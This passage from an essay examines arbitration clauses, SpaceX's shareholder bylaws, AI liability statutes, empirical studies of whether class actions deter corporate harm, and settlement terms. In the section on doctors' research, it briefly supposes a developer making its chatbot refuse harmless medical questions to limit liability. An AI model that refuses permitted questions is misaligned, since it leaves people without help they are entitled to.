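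It is less clear whether an author who also has a ChatGPT account must arbitrate, because OpenAI's clause covers any claim "relating to" its services, even one that arose before the user accepted the terms. Courts may be reluctant to read such language literally. In 2024 Disney argued that a man who had signed up for a trial of its streaming service had to arbitrate his claim over his wife's death after a meal at a Disney World restaurant. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry.

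Children are another uncertain case, because many states let minors cancel contracts they have made, and OpenAI and SpaceXSI both accept users as young as 13 with a parent's permission. SpaceXSI's terms purport to bind the parents as well. SpaceXSI and Anthropic also require individual users to cover the company's costs if their use of Grok or Claude leads to a claim. A bystander can still sue either company, which may then try to recover its costs from the user.

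### Mass arbitration and its limits

Plaintiffs' lawyers found a way to use these clauses against the companies that wrote them. In mass arbitration, a law firm signs up thousands of customers and files a separate claim for each. Arbitration providers typically charge the company a fee per case, so it can owe millions before anyone considers the merits. In 2020, Judge Alsup, who later presided over the authors' case against Anthropic, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers. At $1,900 each, the filing fees came to roughly $9.5 million. Amazon removed the arbitration clause from its consumer terms in 2021 after facing about 75,000 claims, mostly over recordings by its Alexa voice assistant. That experience may be one reason a company with as many users as Google prefers to risk class actions.

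Companies have since redesigned their clauses. Under OpenAI's terms, if 25 or more people represented by the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. At DoorDash's rate, 5,000 separate claims would cost $9.5 million in filing fees, but grouping them into 100 batches would cut that to $190,000. Each claimant must also try to resolve the dispute informally for 60 days before filing. OpenAI can require each claimant to attend an individual settlement conference before filing too, so a law firm with 5,000 clients might have to prepare for 5,000 conferences.

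Courts have sided with both companies and claimants in disputes over mass arbitration. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to make Samsung pay about $4 million in fees for some 35,000 claims, partly because the claimants had not proved they had arbitration agreements with the company. The same year, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to enforce Ticketmaster's rules for mass claims, under which a few test cases could decide the outcome for people who had no say in them. OpenAI's batches are less drastic because every claimant takes part in a hearing, but the Ticketmaster ruling suggests that a court might strike down a batching system it finds too one-sided.

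Mass arbitration can cost a company enough to get its attention, but even when it succeeds, it is a weak way to govern a developer. Lawyers must find and sign up each client, whereas a class action includes all class members automatically. Under OpenAI's terms, an arbitrator can grant relief only to the individual who brings the claim, so nobody can use arbitration to win an order that changes ChatGPT for other users.

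### SpaceX's shareholders

Shareholders can also discipline a developer, for instance by suing if it misled them about the safety of its models and the share price fell when the truth came out. Until recently, companies could not easily obstruct such suits with arbitration clauses. Before a company can sell shares to the public, its registration statement has to take effect, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would not speed up that step for a company that required shareholders to arbitrate. In September 2025 the SEC announced that such a requirement would no longer affect its decision to speed up the step.

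SpaceX was the first major company to take advantage of the change. It raised $75 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, which made it the largest initial public offering ever, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr. Its bylaws channel shareholder disputes as follows:

1. A shareholder must first bring almost any claim in the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024.
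2. If a final judgment holds that this court cannot hear the claim, the dispute goes to binding arbitration.
3. If arbitration is unavailable, the case goes to federal court in Houston, or to the state courts there if the federal court lacks jurisdiction.

SpaceX forbids class actions at every stage, a design the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Only federal courts may hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers most securities fraud. The Texas court must turn those claims away, and they end up in arbitration, where the Federal Arbitration Act is likely to protect the ban on class actions. Claims about the offering fall under the Securities Act of 1933 and can stay in the Texas court. The ban has weaker support there because the 1933 act restricts what rights investors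 can sign away.

The public pension funds of New York and California objected before SpaceX's offering that arbitration eliminates "the lawsuit structure essential to remedying widespread harms", according to *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026). Adam Moskowitz, a class action lawyer, complained to Tully that arbitration also eliminates appeals. That criticism looks mistaken, because Manesh finds that the bylaws require a reasoned decision and let a court review it as fully as an ordinary Texas judgment. In his view, SpaceX has rebuilt federal securities litigation almost in full and left out only the class action.

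SpaceX also gives up the ability to buy a release from all shareholders at once, as it could in a class settlement. If more than three similar claims arrive within three years, the first goes ahead and the others wait. The first result may help estimate what the rest are worth, but it doesn't bind the other shareholders. Shareholders can still bring derivative suits, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf, but only if they own at least 3% of the stock, which was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Tully reports that Elon Musk, the most likely target, is probably the only person with enough shares to bring one.

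Much of this is open to challenge. A court may decide that people who buy shares on an exchange never agreed to the bylaws, or that SpaceX cannot ban class actions in court. Ballard Spahr found few rulings on class waivers that aren't part of an arbitration agreement, and those rulings conflict. The generous right of appeal is also in doubt. The Supreme Court has held that parties can't expand judicial review under the Federal Arbitration Act, so SpaceX chose Texas's arbitration law, which allows it. Manesh considers it an open question which law a federal court would apply.

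Manesh expects public offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI to show whether SpaceX has set a precedent. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, which prohibits mandatory arbitration of shareholders' claims about a company's internal affairs. To copy SpaceX's system in full, they would probably have to reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did in 2024, or persuade a court that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides Delaware's ban.

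### Which AI laws let private people sue

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, although employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, among other duties. Unlike the other two laws, it lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

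The laws aimed at catastrophic risk therefore give the public no right to sue, while SB 243, which covers conversations with individual users, does. But states have limited power to ensure that people can sue together. Under *Concepcion* and later cases, a state cannot exempt a category of claims from arbitration, so an adult who accepted an arbitration clause would probably have to arbitrate an SB 243 claim alone. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment. Arbitration clauses don't bind attorneys general, who never agreed to them.

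Besides the suits over unwanted texts, Goldberg and Hansen cite a woman who filed more than 600 disability suits over hotel websites without planning to stay at the hotels. They worry most about state courts because those courts have looser standing rules. They think no new right is needed, because state consumer protection laws already prohibit companies from selling defective AI or misrepresenting what it can do.

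As a compromise, a legislature could create a private right of action for AI with limits like those Congress placed on securities suits in 1995. Congress required investors to identify the misleading statement and show an actual loss, and Goldberg and Hansen judge that this "largely worked". SB 243 partly does this, since it requires an injury but guarantees at least $1,000 even if the loss was smaller.

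Supporters of private suits reply that public agencies often lack the staff or the will to enforce the law. Illinois's biometric privacy law allows people to sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent, and users sued Facebook under it in 2015. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, and none did so until 2022, when Texas sued Meta. Meta settled for $1.4 billion two years later, so public enforcement can be forceful, but thirteen years is a long time to wait in AI. The delay might be shorter now, because several attorneys general have already sued OpenAI.

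Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could make parts of this debate moot. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them but not child safety rules. The order could not invalidate any state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Preemption of AI-specific laws would not affect many of the pending class actions, because they rest on federal copyright and antitrust law or on general consumer protection statutes.

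### How Europe differs

The European Union relies less on private lawyers. Since 2023 its Representative Actions Directive has required member states to let approved bodies, usually consumer organizations, sue for injunctions or compensation on behalf of many people. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in or may opt out. The loser generally pays the winner's costs, which discourages speculative suits but can also deter a small organization with a good case. Terms that force consumers into arbitration may also be unfair under European law. SpaceXSI's terms for Europeans send disputes to Irish courts and contain no fallback arbitration clause.

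The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, interprets the directive and an AI liability proposal that the EU never adopted as signs of growing recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in proving their cases.

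The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, and companies cannot exclude that liability by contract. Consumer organizations can enforce it through representative actions, so they could bring group claims over injuries from chatbots, which are among the hardest claims to bring as a class action in the United States. They would still have to deal with differences between users, but the presumptions could make causation easier to prove. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help subscribers who paid for more usage than they got.

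## Whether the threat of damages makes companies more careful

Class waivers and limits on who may sue matter for safety because they change the odds that a company will pay for the harm it causes. In the standard economic model, a company takes a precaution only if doing so costs less than the liability it expects to avoid.

### When a precaution costs less than a lawsuit

Suppose a flaw in a chatbot will cost 10 million users $100 each, and the developer could prevent this by spending $200 million before release. Spending $200 million to avoid a $1 billion loss is clearly worthwhile for society, but the developer counts only what it expects to pay. Say there is a 75% chance that someone discovers the flaw, an 80% chance that lawyers then bring a class action, and a 50% chance that the suit ends in a settlement. Multiplied together, these give a 30% chance of paying. If the settlement covers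 20% of the users' losses, the expected liability is:

$1 billion × 30% × 20% = $60 million

The developer comes out $140 million ahead by leaving the flaw in.

A similar formula in Simard's *A View from Within the Fortune 500* (2014) adds the cost of defending the suit, which a company also avoids by preventing the harm. With a 60% chance of a suit and a $50 million defense, that adds $30 million, which isn't nearly enough to change the decision. A class waiver would instead reduce the incentive to prevent the harm, because if one user in a thousand went to arbitration and won the full $100, the damages would total only $1 million.

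A court or legislature could restore the incentive by multiplying the damages. For the developer to expect to pay for all the harm, the multiplier has to cancel out both the chance of escaping and the discount in the settlement:

1 ÷ (30% × 20%) ≈ 16.7

The settlement would then be about $3.3 billion. That is more than the users lost, because it has to make up for the 70% of cases in which the developer pays nothing. Any multiplier above 3.3 would make this precaution worth its cost to the developer, but courts rarely know what a precaution would have cost. They don't need that information to use the full multiplier, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The calculation assumes that bigger claims settle as often and for the same share of the loss, but a company facing a $3.3 billion settlement would probably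 fight harder.

Actual multipliers don't follow this formula. Federal antitrust law triples damages, which in this example would raise the expected liability to $180 million, just short of the cost of the precaution. Statutory damages can be too high. The suit over shared ChatGPT queries seeks $5,000 per violation, so even a company that expected to pay only 6% of that amount would face $300 per user for a $100 loss, and it might withdraw a useful product to avoid the risk.

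### Whether companies see the suits coming

The model works only if executives can estimate these odds when they make the decision. Some critics say they can't, because class actions hit companies more or less at random. Fitzpatrick, a law professor who defends class actions, replies in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?* (2022) that large companies pay lawyers to predict lawsuits. A company with a 50% chance of losing a suit can count half the potential cost instead of ignoring it. The review received funding from an endowment of the AAJ, the trial lawyers' association, but it also lists studies that count against its conclusion.

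Simard sent a questionnaire to the top lawyer at every company on the 2011 Fortune 500 list, and 49 replied. Of those who answered, 75% rated their ability to anticipate class actions based on novel legal theories as low, while 75% rated it as high for mature disputes, in which earlier cases had settled most of the law and facts.

Fitzpatrick cites Simard's survey as evidence that class actions are predictable, because a quarter of the lawyers reported at least a moderate ability to foresee even novel suits. But that quarter is only five of the 20 lawyers who answered the question. Simard concludes that class actions over small losses may deter less than people expect. Of 25 companies that had faced a mature suit and answered a question about their history, 21 had faced an earlier suit over a similar dispute. Companies that kept well informed about suits against their competitors, and used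 the information in business decisions, were no better at avoiding mature suits. About 53% of them had faced one, compared with 47% of the others, and in so small a sample the difference could easily be chance.

These results are weaker evidence against deterrence than they look. The survey counted only filed suits, so a company that dropped a practice because it foresaw a suit would have had nothing to report. A company may also face two suits over the same past conduct, which it can no longer change. And corporate lawyers have an obvious reason to play down the usefulness of class actions.

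Experiments can show how people respond to the threat of damages without waiting for a lawsuit. Simard describes one in which Cardi and colleagues gave more than 700 law students scenarios such as using a phone while driving. Students told they might have to pay damages were about as willing to take the risk as those told they faced no liability. Eisenberg and Engel had people play a 30-round game in which each player could contribute to a common fund or keep the money. Contributions declined over time when a player could recover only their own loss from someone who held back, but stayed roughly stable when the player could recover the whole group's loss, as in a class action. This is one of the few direct comparisons between class-sized and individual damages, but its players were individuals who could adjust every round, whereas a company may wait years for a verdict.

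### When investors found it harder to sue

Most of the evidence on real class actions concerns securities fraud, which accounted for nearly half of the class actions pending in federal court in 2004. In July 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states made these suits harder to win, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ruling Tightens Standard in Investors' Fraud Suits* (1999). Investors suing Silicon Graphics, a computer maker, had to set out facts that strongly suggested deliberate recklessness before they could demand the company's documents. The ruling was a surprise because the court had been one of the easiest for investors.

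Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. He compared companies based in those states with companies elsewhere, before and after the ruling. He found that restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, became more common among the affected companies. The increase was concentrated among companies most likely to face suits with merit.

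An early draft of the study, *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* (2012), estimates the effect separately for companies with more than $100 million in assets in often-sued industries, such as software, hardware and biotechnology. After the ruling, their likelihood of a restatement rose by nearly 3% relative to similar companies elsewhere. They also began to book revenue earlier, by an average of 3.7% of quarterly revenue. Before the ruling they had been more cautious than their peers in other states, and afterward the gap closed.

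One weakness is that the draft covers 1997 to 2001, the years of the dot-com boom and crash. Technology companies in other states are a reasonable comparison group, but Silicon Valley may still have been different. A second problem, which affects the whole field, is that researchers observe misreporting only partially, as *The Impact of Litigation Risk on the Commission and Detection* (2026) points out. A restatement shows that somebody caught an error. If lawsuits help expose bad accounts, making suits harder should reduce the number of restatements, and Hopkins may have underestimated the effect.

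Fitzpatrick counts five studies that found class actions deter, four of them about what companies tell investors. In two of those four, companies disclosed less after a 2010 Supreme Court decision protected some foreign companies from American securities class actions. A third found that companies at higher risk of a suit gave more information on business risks, in plainer language, than others. The gap narrowed after regulators required all companies to disclose those risks. Fitzpatrick also found one study with the opposite result, in which Canadian companies disclosed more than American ones even though the American companies were more exposed to litigation. He gives it less weight because the two countries differ in many other ways.

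More disclosure is a limited success, because a company that adds a page of warnings to its annual report may have done no more than one that lengthens its consent form. The fourth study is more useful because it concerns conduct. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal found that a class action over manipulated earnings discouraged other companies in the same industry or region from manipulating theirs. They used restatements by 2,249 companies between 1997 and 2008, according to *Securities Litigation Deters Corporate Peers from Similar Misconduct* (Bass, 2015), an article published by a law firm that represents investors.

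Managers can also lawfully raise this year's profits through decisions that cost the company later. That is closer to what a developer does when it cuts back on safety testing to release a model sooner. *Does Litigation Encourage or Deter Real Earnings Management?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that securities suits deter these decisions too.

In the remaining study in Fitzpatrick's group, the economists Block, Nold and Sidak (1981) compared the markup on white bread between 1965 and 1976 with the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division. A bigger budget made no difference to markups until 1972, when bakers first faced a serious threat of class actions over price fixing. After that, markups were lower when the budget was bigger. Class settlements in the industry were almost ten times as large as government fines, so the economists concluded that bakers feared the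 private suits that followed an investigation more than the investigation itself. Markups are only a rough sign of price fixing, and a study of one industry over twelve years can't rule out other explanations. If the conclusion is right, though, private suits and public enforcement work best together.

While these studies all concern the threat of a suit, Heflin, Kim, Moon and Pierce (2025) examined companies that investors actually sued, using more than 1,500 suits from 1996 to 2016. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Companies Sued for Securities Fraud Adopt More Conservative Accounting*, those companies began to recognize bad news faster relative to good news, while similar companies showed almost no change. The effect lasted about three years and then gradually disappeared. It also spread to other clients of the same audit office. Courts dismissed more than half the suits, so damages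 can't be the whole explanation. Suits usually follow bad news, which may itself have made some companies more careful. More cautious accounts also aren't always more accurate.

### Doctors, pilots and individual suits

Researchers have studied individual suits much more, and they have measured injuries and deaths directly. Their results offer less support for deterrence. They have studied medical malpractice the most because many states have capped what patients can recover for pain and suffering, which lets them compare states with and without caps.

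*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that caps on damages were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. An earlier draft compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that didn't, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research. Preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the five states, but deaths did not noticeably increase. The data came from billing records, which miss some injuries, and other changes in the same states may explain the rise.

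Engstrom found the result surprising because malpractice law gives doctors only a weak incentive to be careful. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims yields nothing. A doctor who negligently injures a patient therefore has roughly a 1 in 60 chance of facing a claim that pays, so by the earlier formula damages would have to be 60 times the loss. Most doctors also carry insurance, and their premiums usually don't depend on their own records.

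The wider literature mostly contradicts Zabinski and Black. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and concluded that caps on damages generally don't make patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, paid for the review. Courtemanche and Garuccio also acknowledge that a finding of no effect sometimes means only that the data were too imprecise to detect one. Still, they report that caps reduced the use of many treatments without clearly harming patients, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to provide care of little value.

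In one study in their review, Frakes and Jena found that changing the legal standard of care reduced preventable complications in areas where care had been poor, but made no detectable difference where it was already good. A clear rule about what counts as careless may do more to prevent harm than larger damages for breaking a vague one.

Small planes are the best-known case of less liability coinciding with fewer accidents. In 1994 Congress exempted manufacturers from product liability claims over small planes that were at least 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit to estimate the law's effect. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Mother Jones (2013) reported that owners retired old aircraft, flew less at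 night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans.

The study isolates the behavior of owners and pilots, because the manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. Owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay for an accident, as the economic model predicts for anyone who starts to bear a larger share of the cost. The study doesn't show that manufacturers are just as careful without the threat of lawsuits.

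Reducing liability can also improve safety. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, point out that lower liability costs may make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. Simard describes their results as mixed. Several limits on damages and liability were associated with fewer accidental deaths, but one reform, which reduces a victim's award by what insurance has already paid, was associated with more.

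Fitzpatrick puts more weight on studies with the opposite result, such as one that found that making bartenders liable for drunk customers reduced traffic deaths. In his notes, he cites Viscusi and Moore, who found that industries with more product liability spend more on product research, but that the effect can weaken or reverse when liability becomes very large. Viscusi also found no sign that punitive damages reduced chemical accidents.

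### Who ends up paying

A common objection to the model is that decision-makers don't pay for their decisions. Hopkins's draft reports that individual directors and executives contribute about 0.4% of securities settlements on average, while companies and their insurers cover most of the rest. At that rate, an executive's share of the $60 million expected liability in the chatbot example would be $240,000. Gary Winnick, the founder of the telecommunications company Global Crossing, made one of the largest personal contributions on record when he paid $55 million toward a settlement. He had made more than $730 million by selling shares before the company collapsed.

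Fitzpatrick has two replies to this objection. First, boards can link executives' pay to the company's later results, for example with stock options that vest over several years, and most companies do. Second, if executives don't care when a lawsuit costs the company money, they wouldn't care when customers leave either, yet critics of class actions usually trust the market to discipline executives.

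The second reply is less convincing because lost customers reduce this quarter's revenue, whereas a settlement may arrive after the executive has left. The first reply depends on whether the board wants its executives to worry about lawsuits at all. But the companies in Hopkins's study also had insurance and widely scattered shareholders, and their accounts still changed when the threat of suits receded. The objection is a good reason to expect a smaller effect than the model predicts, but not to expect no effect.

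Insurance can weaken the incentive further, since an insurer spreads one company's losses over many policyholders. The effect is smaller if premiums rise when a company behaves badly, but doctors' premiums usually don't rise after bad conduct. Critics also object that companies pass the cost of settlements on to their customers. Fitzpatrick answers that the worst offenders would then charge the highest prices and lose business to more careful rivals. This depends on customers being able to switch easily, and it works less well if every developer faces similar suits.

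Lawsuits place some burdens directly on executives, who may have to testify under oath and explain the case to reporters. Fitzpatrick cites a few studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred more strongly than the money. This would help explain why the companies in the study by Heflin and colleagues became more cautious even though most of the suits failed.

### Which results carry over to AI developers

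The securities studies apply most directly. Hopkins's high-risk group included many California technology companies, and he measured how companies responded to losing the threat of class actions, which SpaceX has tried to remove through its bylaws. If his result carries over, SpaceX should report its finances more aggressively than a developer that goes public without banning class actions. The disclosure studies suggest that it would also tell shareholders less about the risks of its models. Anyone could check both predictions once more developers are public.

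The finding that suits spread caution to competitors is also likely to hold for frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and they all know when plaintiffs sue one of the others. The extra caution may not last, however. Three years of it would cover several generations of models, but if it then faded, plaintiffs would have to keep suing to maintain it.

It is much less clear that the threat of damages would delay a dangerous model. A company can cheaply record revenue more cautiously or correct a misleading subscription advertisement, but a developer that holds back a model can lose its lead over competitors. If a month's delay would cost $500 million in lost business, then at the 6% rate in the chatbot example, the delay would have to prevent more than $8.3 billion in harm before the threat of lawsuits made it worthwhile.

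Delay can also weaken the threat of damages. In the Google Assistant case, the judge scheduled the final settlement hearing for about seven years after the complaint. A company that can earn 20% a year on its money would value a $60 million payment seven years away at less than $17 million today. Developers that expect to grow very fast have even more reason to discount a distant settlement.

Frontier developers' funding strengthens the threat of damages in one respect, because they can pay for most ordinary harms, though not for a catastrophe. By contrast, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that many companies selling AI legal services are young and short of money, so they have little reason to worry about damages larger than their assets. In the model, wealth alone doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful, because a rich company that wants to maximize profit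 still prefers to save $60 million. But investors who are willing to fund heavy losses to win a market may also be willing to fund settlements.

Simard's survey suggests that developers will struggle to foresee many of the suits they face, because the legal theories are new. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains why injuries are especially hard to predict. A defendant is normally liable only for foreseeable harm, but a language model's output is partly random, and the user helps to determine what happens. The paper warns that without a better way to divide the blame, victims may go uncompensated or developers may face "radically unpredictable exposure". Developers can't use such an unpredictable threat to decide which precautions to take.

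*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to relying on negligence suits for a similar reason. Judges and juries would decide how much care a developer owes when its customers misuse a model to harm other people, and the developer might not learn the standard until it had lost a case. The malpractice study by Frakes and Jena suggests that this uncertainty is a real drawback. The law should become more predictable as cases accumulate, and copyright suits over training data are already further along than suits over what AI agents do.

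The aviation study is most relevant to models whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer has published the weights, it has about as much control over the model as a manufacturer has over a plane it sold 18 years ago, and making the developer pay for accidents could leave users less careful. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has more control, because it can change the model or cut off a user at any time. The comparison is also weaker for harm to people who are not using the model, because a careless pilot may die in the crash, while a company that deploys an AI agent carelessly may injure only strangers.

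The research on doctors suggests that liability can encourage the wrong precautions. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can order an extra test that protects the doctor more than the patient. A developer could similarly add warnings or make its chatbot refuse harmless medical questions. These steps are cheaper and easier to show a jury than a long investigation into whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching.

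## What settlements have required companies to do

Most class actions settle, so a suit usually changes a company's behavior directly only if the lawyers write a change into the settlement. They often write in very little, because terms that are cheap for the company can suit everyone negotiating.

### Why both sides may prefer cheap terms

In July 2014 the property website Zillow agreed to buy a rival, Trulia, for about $3.5 billion in stock. Four Trulia shareholders filed nearly identical class actions, claiming that the board had accepted too low a price. Within four months the lawyers agreed that Trulia would give shareholders some extra information before they voted on the merger, and that the class would give up every claim connected with it, including claims nobody had discovered yet. Shareholders would receive no money, while their lawyers could ask for up to $375,000. The judge,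 Andre Bouchard, noted in *In re Trulia, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016) that no shareholder had objected.

Trulia's directors wanted to close the merger and avoid being sued over it later. Adding a few pages to a filing cost almost nothing, whereas an injunction could have stopped the merger. The plaintiffs' lawyers could have pushed for a higher price, but they would have worked for months without pay and might have lost. Instead they reviewed some documents, questioned two directors and a banker, and stood to collect a fee. Another Delaware judge, William Allen, described the pattern in 1995, writing that defendants who fail to get such a suit dismissed often settle "for a peppercorn [a token payment] and a fee".

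Once the two sides have agreed to settle, neither has a reason to criticize the deal in court. The judge also has little evidence to assess it, because the lawyers stop gathering facts when a settlement looks likely (Fisch, Griffith and Solomon 2015, *Confronting the Peppercorn Settlement in Merger Litigation*).

Class members can object to a settlement, but very few do. The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) covers 149 consumer settlements. Only 0.01% of the people who received notice opted out, and 0.0003% objected. At those rates, if 10 million people received notice, 1,000 would opt out and 30 would object. Because each member has so little at stake, their silence isn't good evidence that they approve of the settlement.

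### How judges check the deal

Delaware judges weigh the claims that class members give up in a settlement against what they receive. In July 2015, one refused to approve a settlement over the sale of Aeroflex, an electronics company. He found that extra disclosures and small changes to the merger agreement did not justify an "intergalactic release" of claims, according to Law360's *Is ‘Peppercorn’ No Longer Sufficient To Settle M&A Suits?* (2015).

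Nobody in the courtroom opposed the Trulia deal, so Bouchard accepted a brief from Sean Griffith, a law professor who had objected to similar settlements. *Objections to Disclosure Settlements*, a how-to guide for objectors that Griffith later wrote with Rickey, blames the problem partly on former opponents who "join hands" to defend a compromise. After the hearing, the lawyers narrowed the release and dropped the undiscovered claims from it. Bouchard still rejected the settlement because he found that none of the new information was even helpful to shareholders. He also announced a stricter test for later cases. According to Walsh and Sims's *Trulia and the Demise of “Disclosure Only” Settlements in Delaware*, the disclosures must now correct a plainly material error or omission, and the release may cover only claims about disclosure.

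Federal judges can also press for better terms by rejecting a settlement. In 2020 Judge James Donato refused to approve a $550 million settlement over Facebook's collection of face scans, and the company raised its offer to $650 million. But judges can only approve or reject a settlement, so they cannot add a useful change in the company's conduct that the lawyers never discussed.

### Merger suits that produced paperwork

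Merger litigation is the clearest example of suits that produced paperwork, and researchers have found that it achieved little. Shareholders challenged 93% of deals worth more than $100 million in 2012 and 97.5% in 2013, when they filed an average of seven suits per deal. In most settlements, shareholders received only extra disclosures, while their lawyers received about $500,000 on average. Fisch and her colleagues considered it implausible that so many companies with expensive lawyers and bankers had all left out something important.

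*Fixing Merger Litigation* summarizes a study of 453 mergers between 2005 and 2012 that tested the value of the disclosures. Companies already have good reason to publish good news about their mergers, so any disclosure forced by a lawsuit should be bad news and should reduce votes for the merger. The study found no such effect. Higher legal fees were not associated with fewer votes for the merger either, which suggests that judges were not managing to award higher fees for better disclosures.

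Votes are not a sensitive measure of whether disclosures help, though, because shareholders approve nearly every merger. In Trulia, 99% of the shares that voted were in favor. The study also found only weak evidence that settlements that *raised the price* increased support, which makes it less surprising that more information didn't. Even so, nobody has produced comparable evidence that the disclosures helped, and half a million dollars is a lot to pay for a benefit that hasn't been detected.

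Bouchard's ruling largely ended these settlements in Delaware, but the suits moved to federal court. *Mootness Fees* (Cain, Fisch and colleagues, 2019) found that only 4% of litigated deals faced a federal suit in 2014, but a large majority did by 2018. In federal court, the company voluntarily adds some disclosures, the plaintiffs drop the suit because it no longer has a purpose, and the company pays their lawyers, typically between $50,000 and $300,000. Lawyers collected such a fee in at least 63% of the cases litigated in 2018. Judges never review most of these arrangements, because federal rules require approval only after a court has certified a class.

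Shareholders did gain something from the move, since a suit that ends this way leaves their claims intact and the fees are smaller. But the episode suggests that making judges stricter may not be enough to fix class actions, because lawyers who can earn a fee for paperwork will look for a court or procedure in which nobody checks it.

### Whether anyone stopped scanning faces

Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, a company that scans a person's face without written consent owes $1,000 if the violation was careless and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, and the person doesn't have to prove a loss. According to the federal appeals court opinion *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), Facebook paid $650 million under the law, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million.

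The law allows scanning with consent, so the easiest way to comply is to ask for it. In its settlement, TikTok promised not to collect users' biometric data unless its privacy policy disclosed the collection. This required only boilerplate consent, since a company can keep such a promise by editing its policy. A few months after the two sides filed the deal in 2021, TikTok changed its U.S. privacy policy to say that it might collect "faceprints and voiceprints".

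In settling a class action over face recognition, Facebook agreed to turn the feature off by default for everyone who had not opted in, and to delete class members' stored face templates unless they gave express consent. In November 2021, about eight months after the court approved the settlement, Facebook shut down the whole feature and said it would delete more than a billion templates. The shutdown can't be attributed to the settlement alone, because the settlement didn't require it and Facebook was also under pressure from regulators. In 2024 its parent, Meta, began testing face recognition again for narrower purposes, such as detecting scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces.

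Clearview AI has never stopped copying photographs from public websites and selling a search engine that identifies people by their faces. When people in its database sued, the mediator warned that Clearview could not afford a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore negotiated for a share of the company. The class would receive the value of a 23% stake if Clearview went public or was sold, or 17% of its revenue over a set period. At a valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $51.75 million. *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a way to recover money from companies that are in practice judgment-proof, or unable to pay what they might owe.

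Clearview accepted no new limits on its business. Two class members, with help from the advocacy group Public Citizen, objected that people who had sued to stop an invasion of their privacy would now profit from its expansion. All eight original named plaintiffs had also refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others.

In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval for a different reason. Illinois residents were to receive ten shares each and people in most other states only one, and none of the named plaintiffs belonged solely to the one-share group. The court saw no inherent problem with paying the class in equity or with not requiring the company to change its conduct. It reasoned that Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business model, and that the strongest claims for an injunction had already led to one in another case.

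In that other case, which was not a class action for money, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois state court and settled in 2022. Under that settlement, Clearview may not give private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law, and it must let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. The ACLU settlement changed who can search the faces Clearview collects, while the class settlement would have changed only who profits. The ACLU settlement didn't stop Clearview from collecting faces either.

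### Data breaches and unclaimed money

Companies that lose their customers' data can offer free credit monitoring, a service that alerts people to new loans in their name. This costs even less than a settlement and may help them avoid a suit. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied which data breaches led to lawsuits and found that the odds of a suit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company offered free monitoring. Companies that offer it may also be more careful in other ways, but the finding still gives corporate lawyers a reason to recommend monitoring, even though it does nothing to prevent the next breach.

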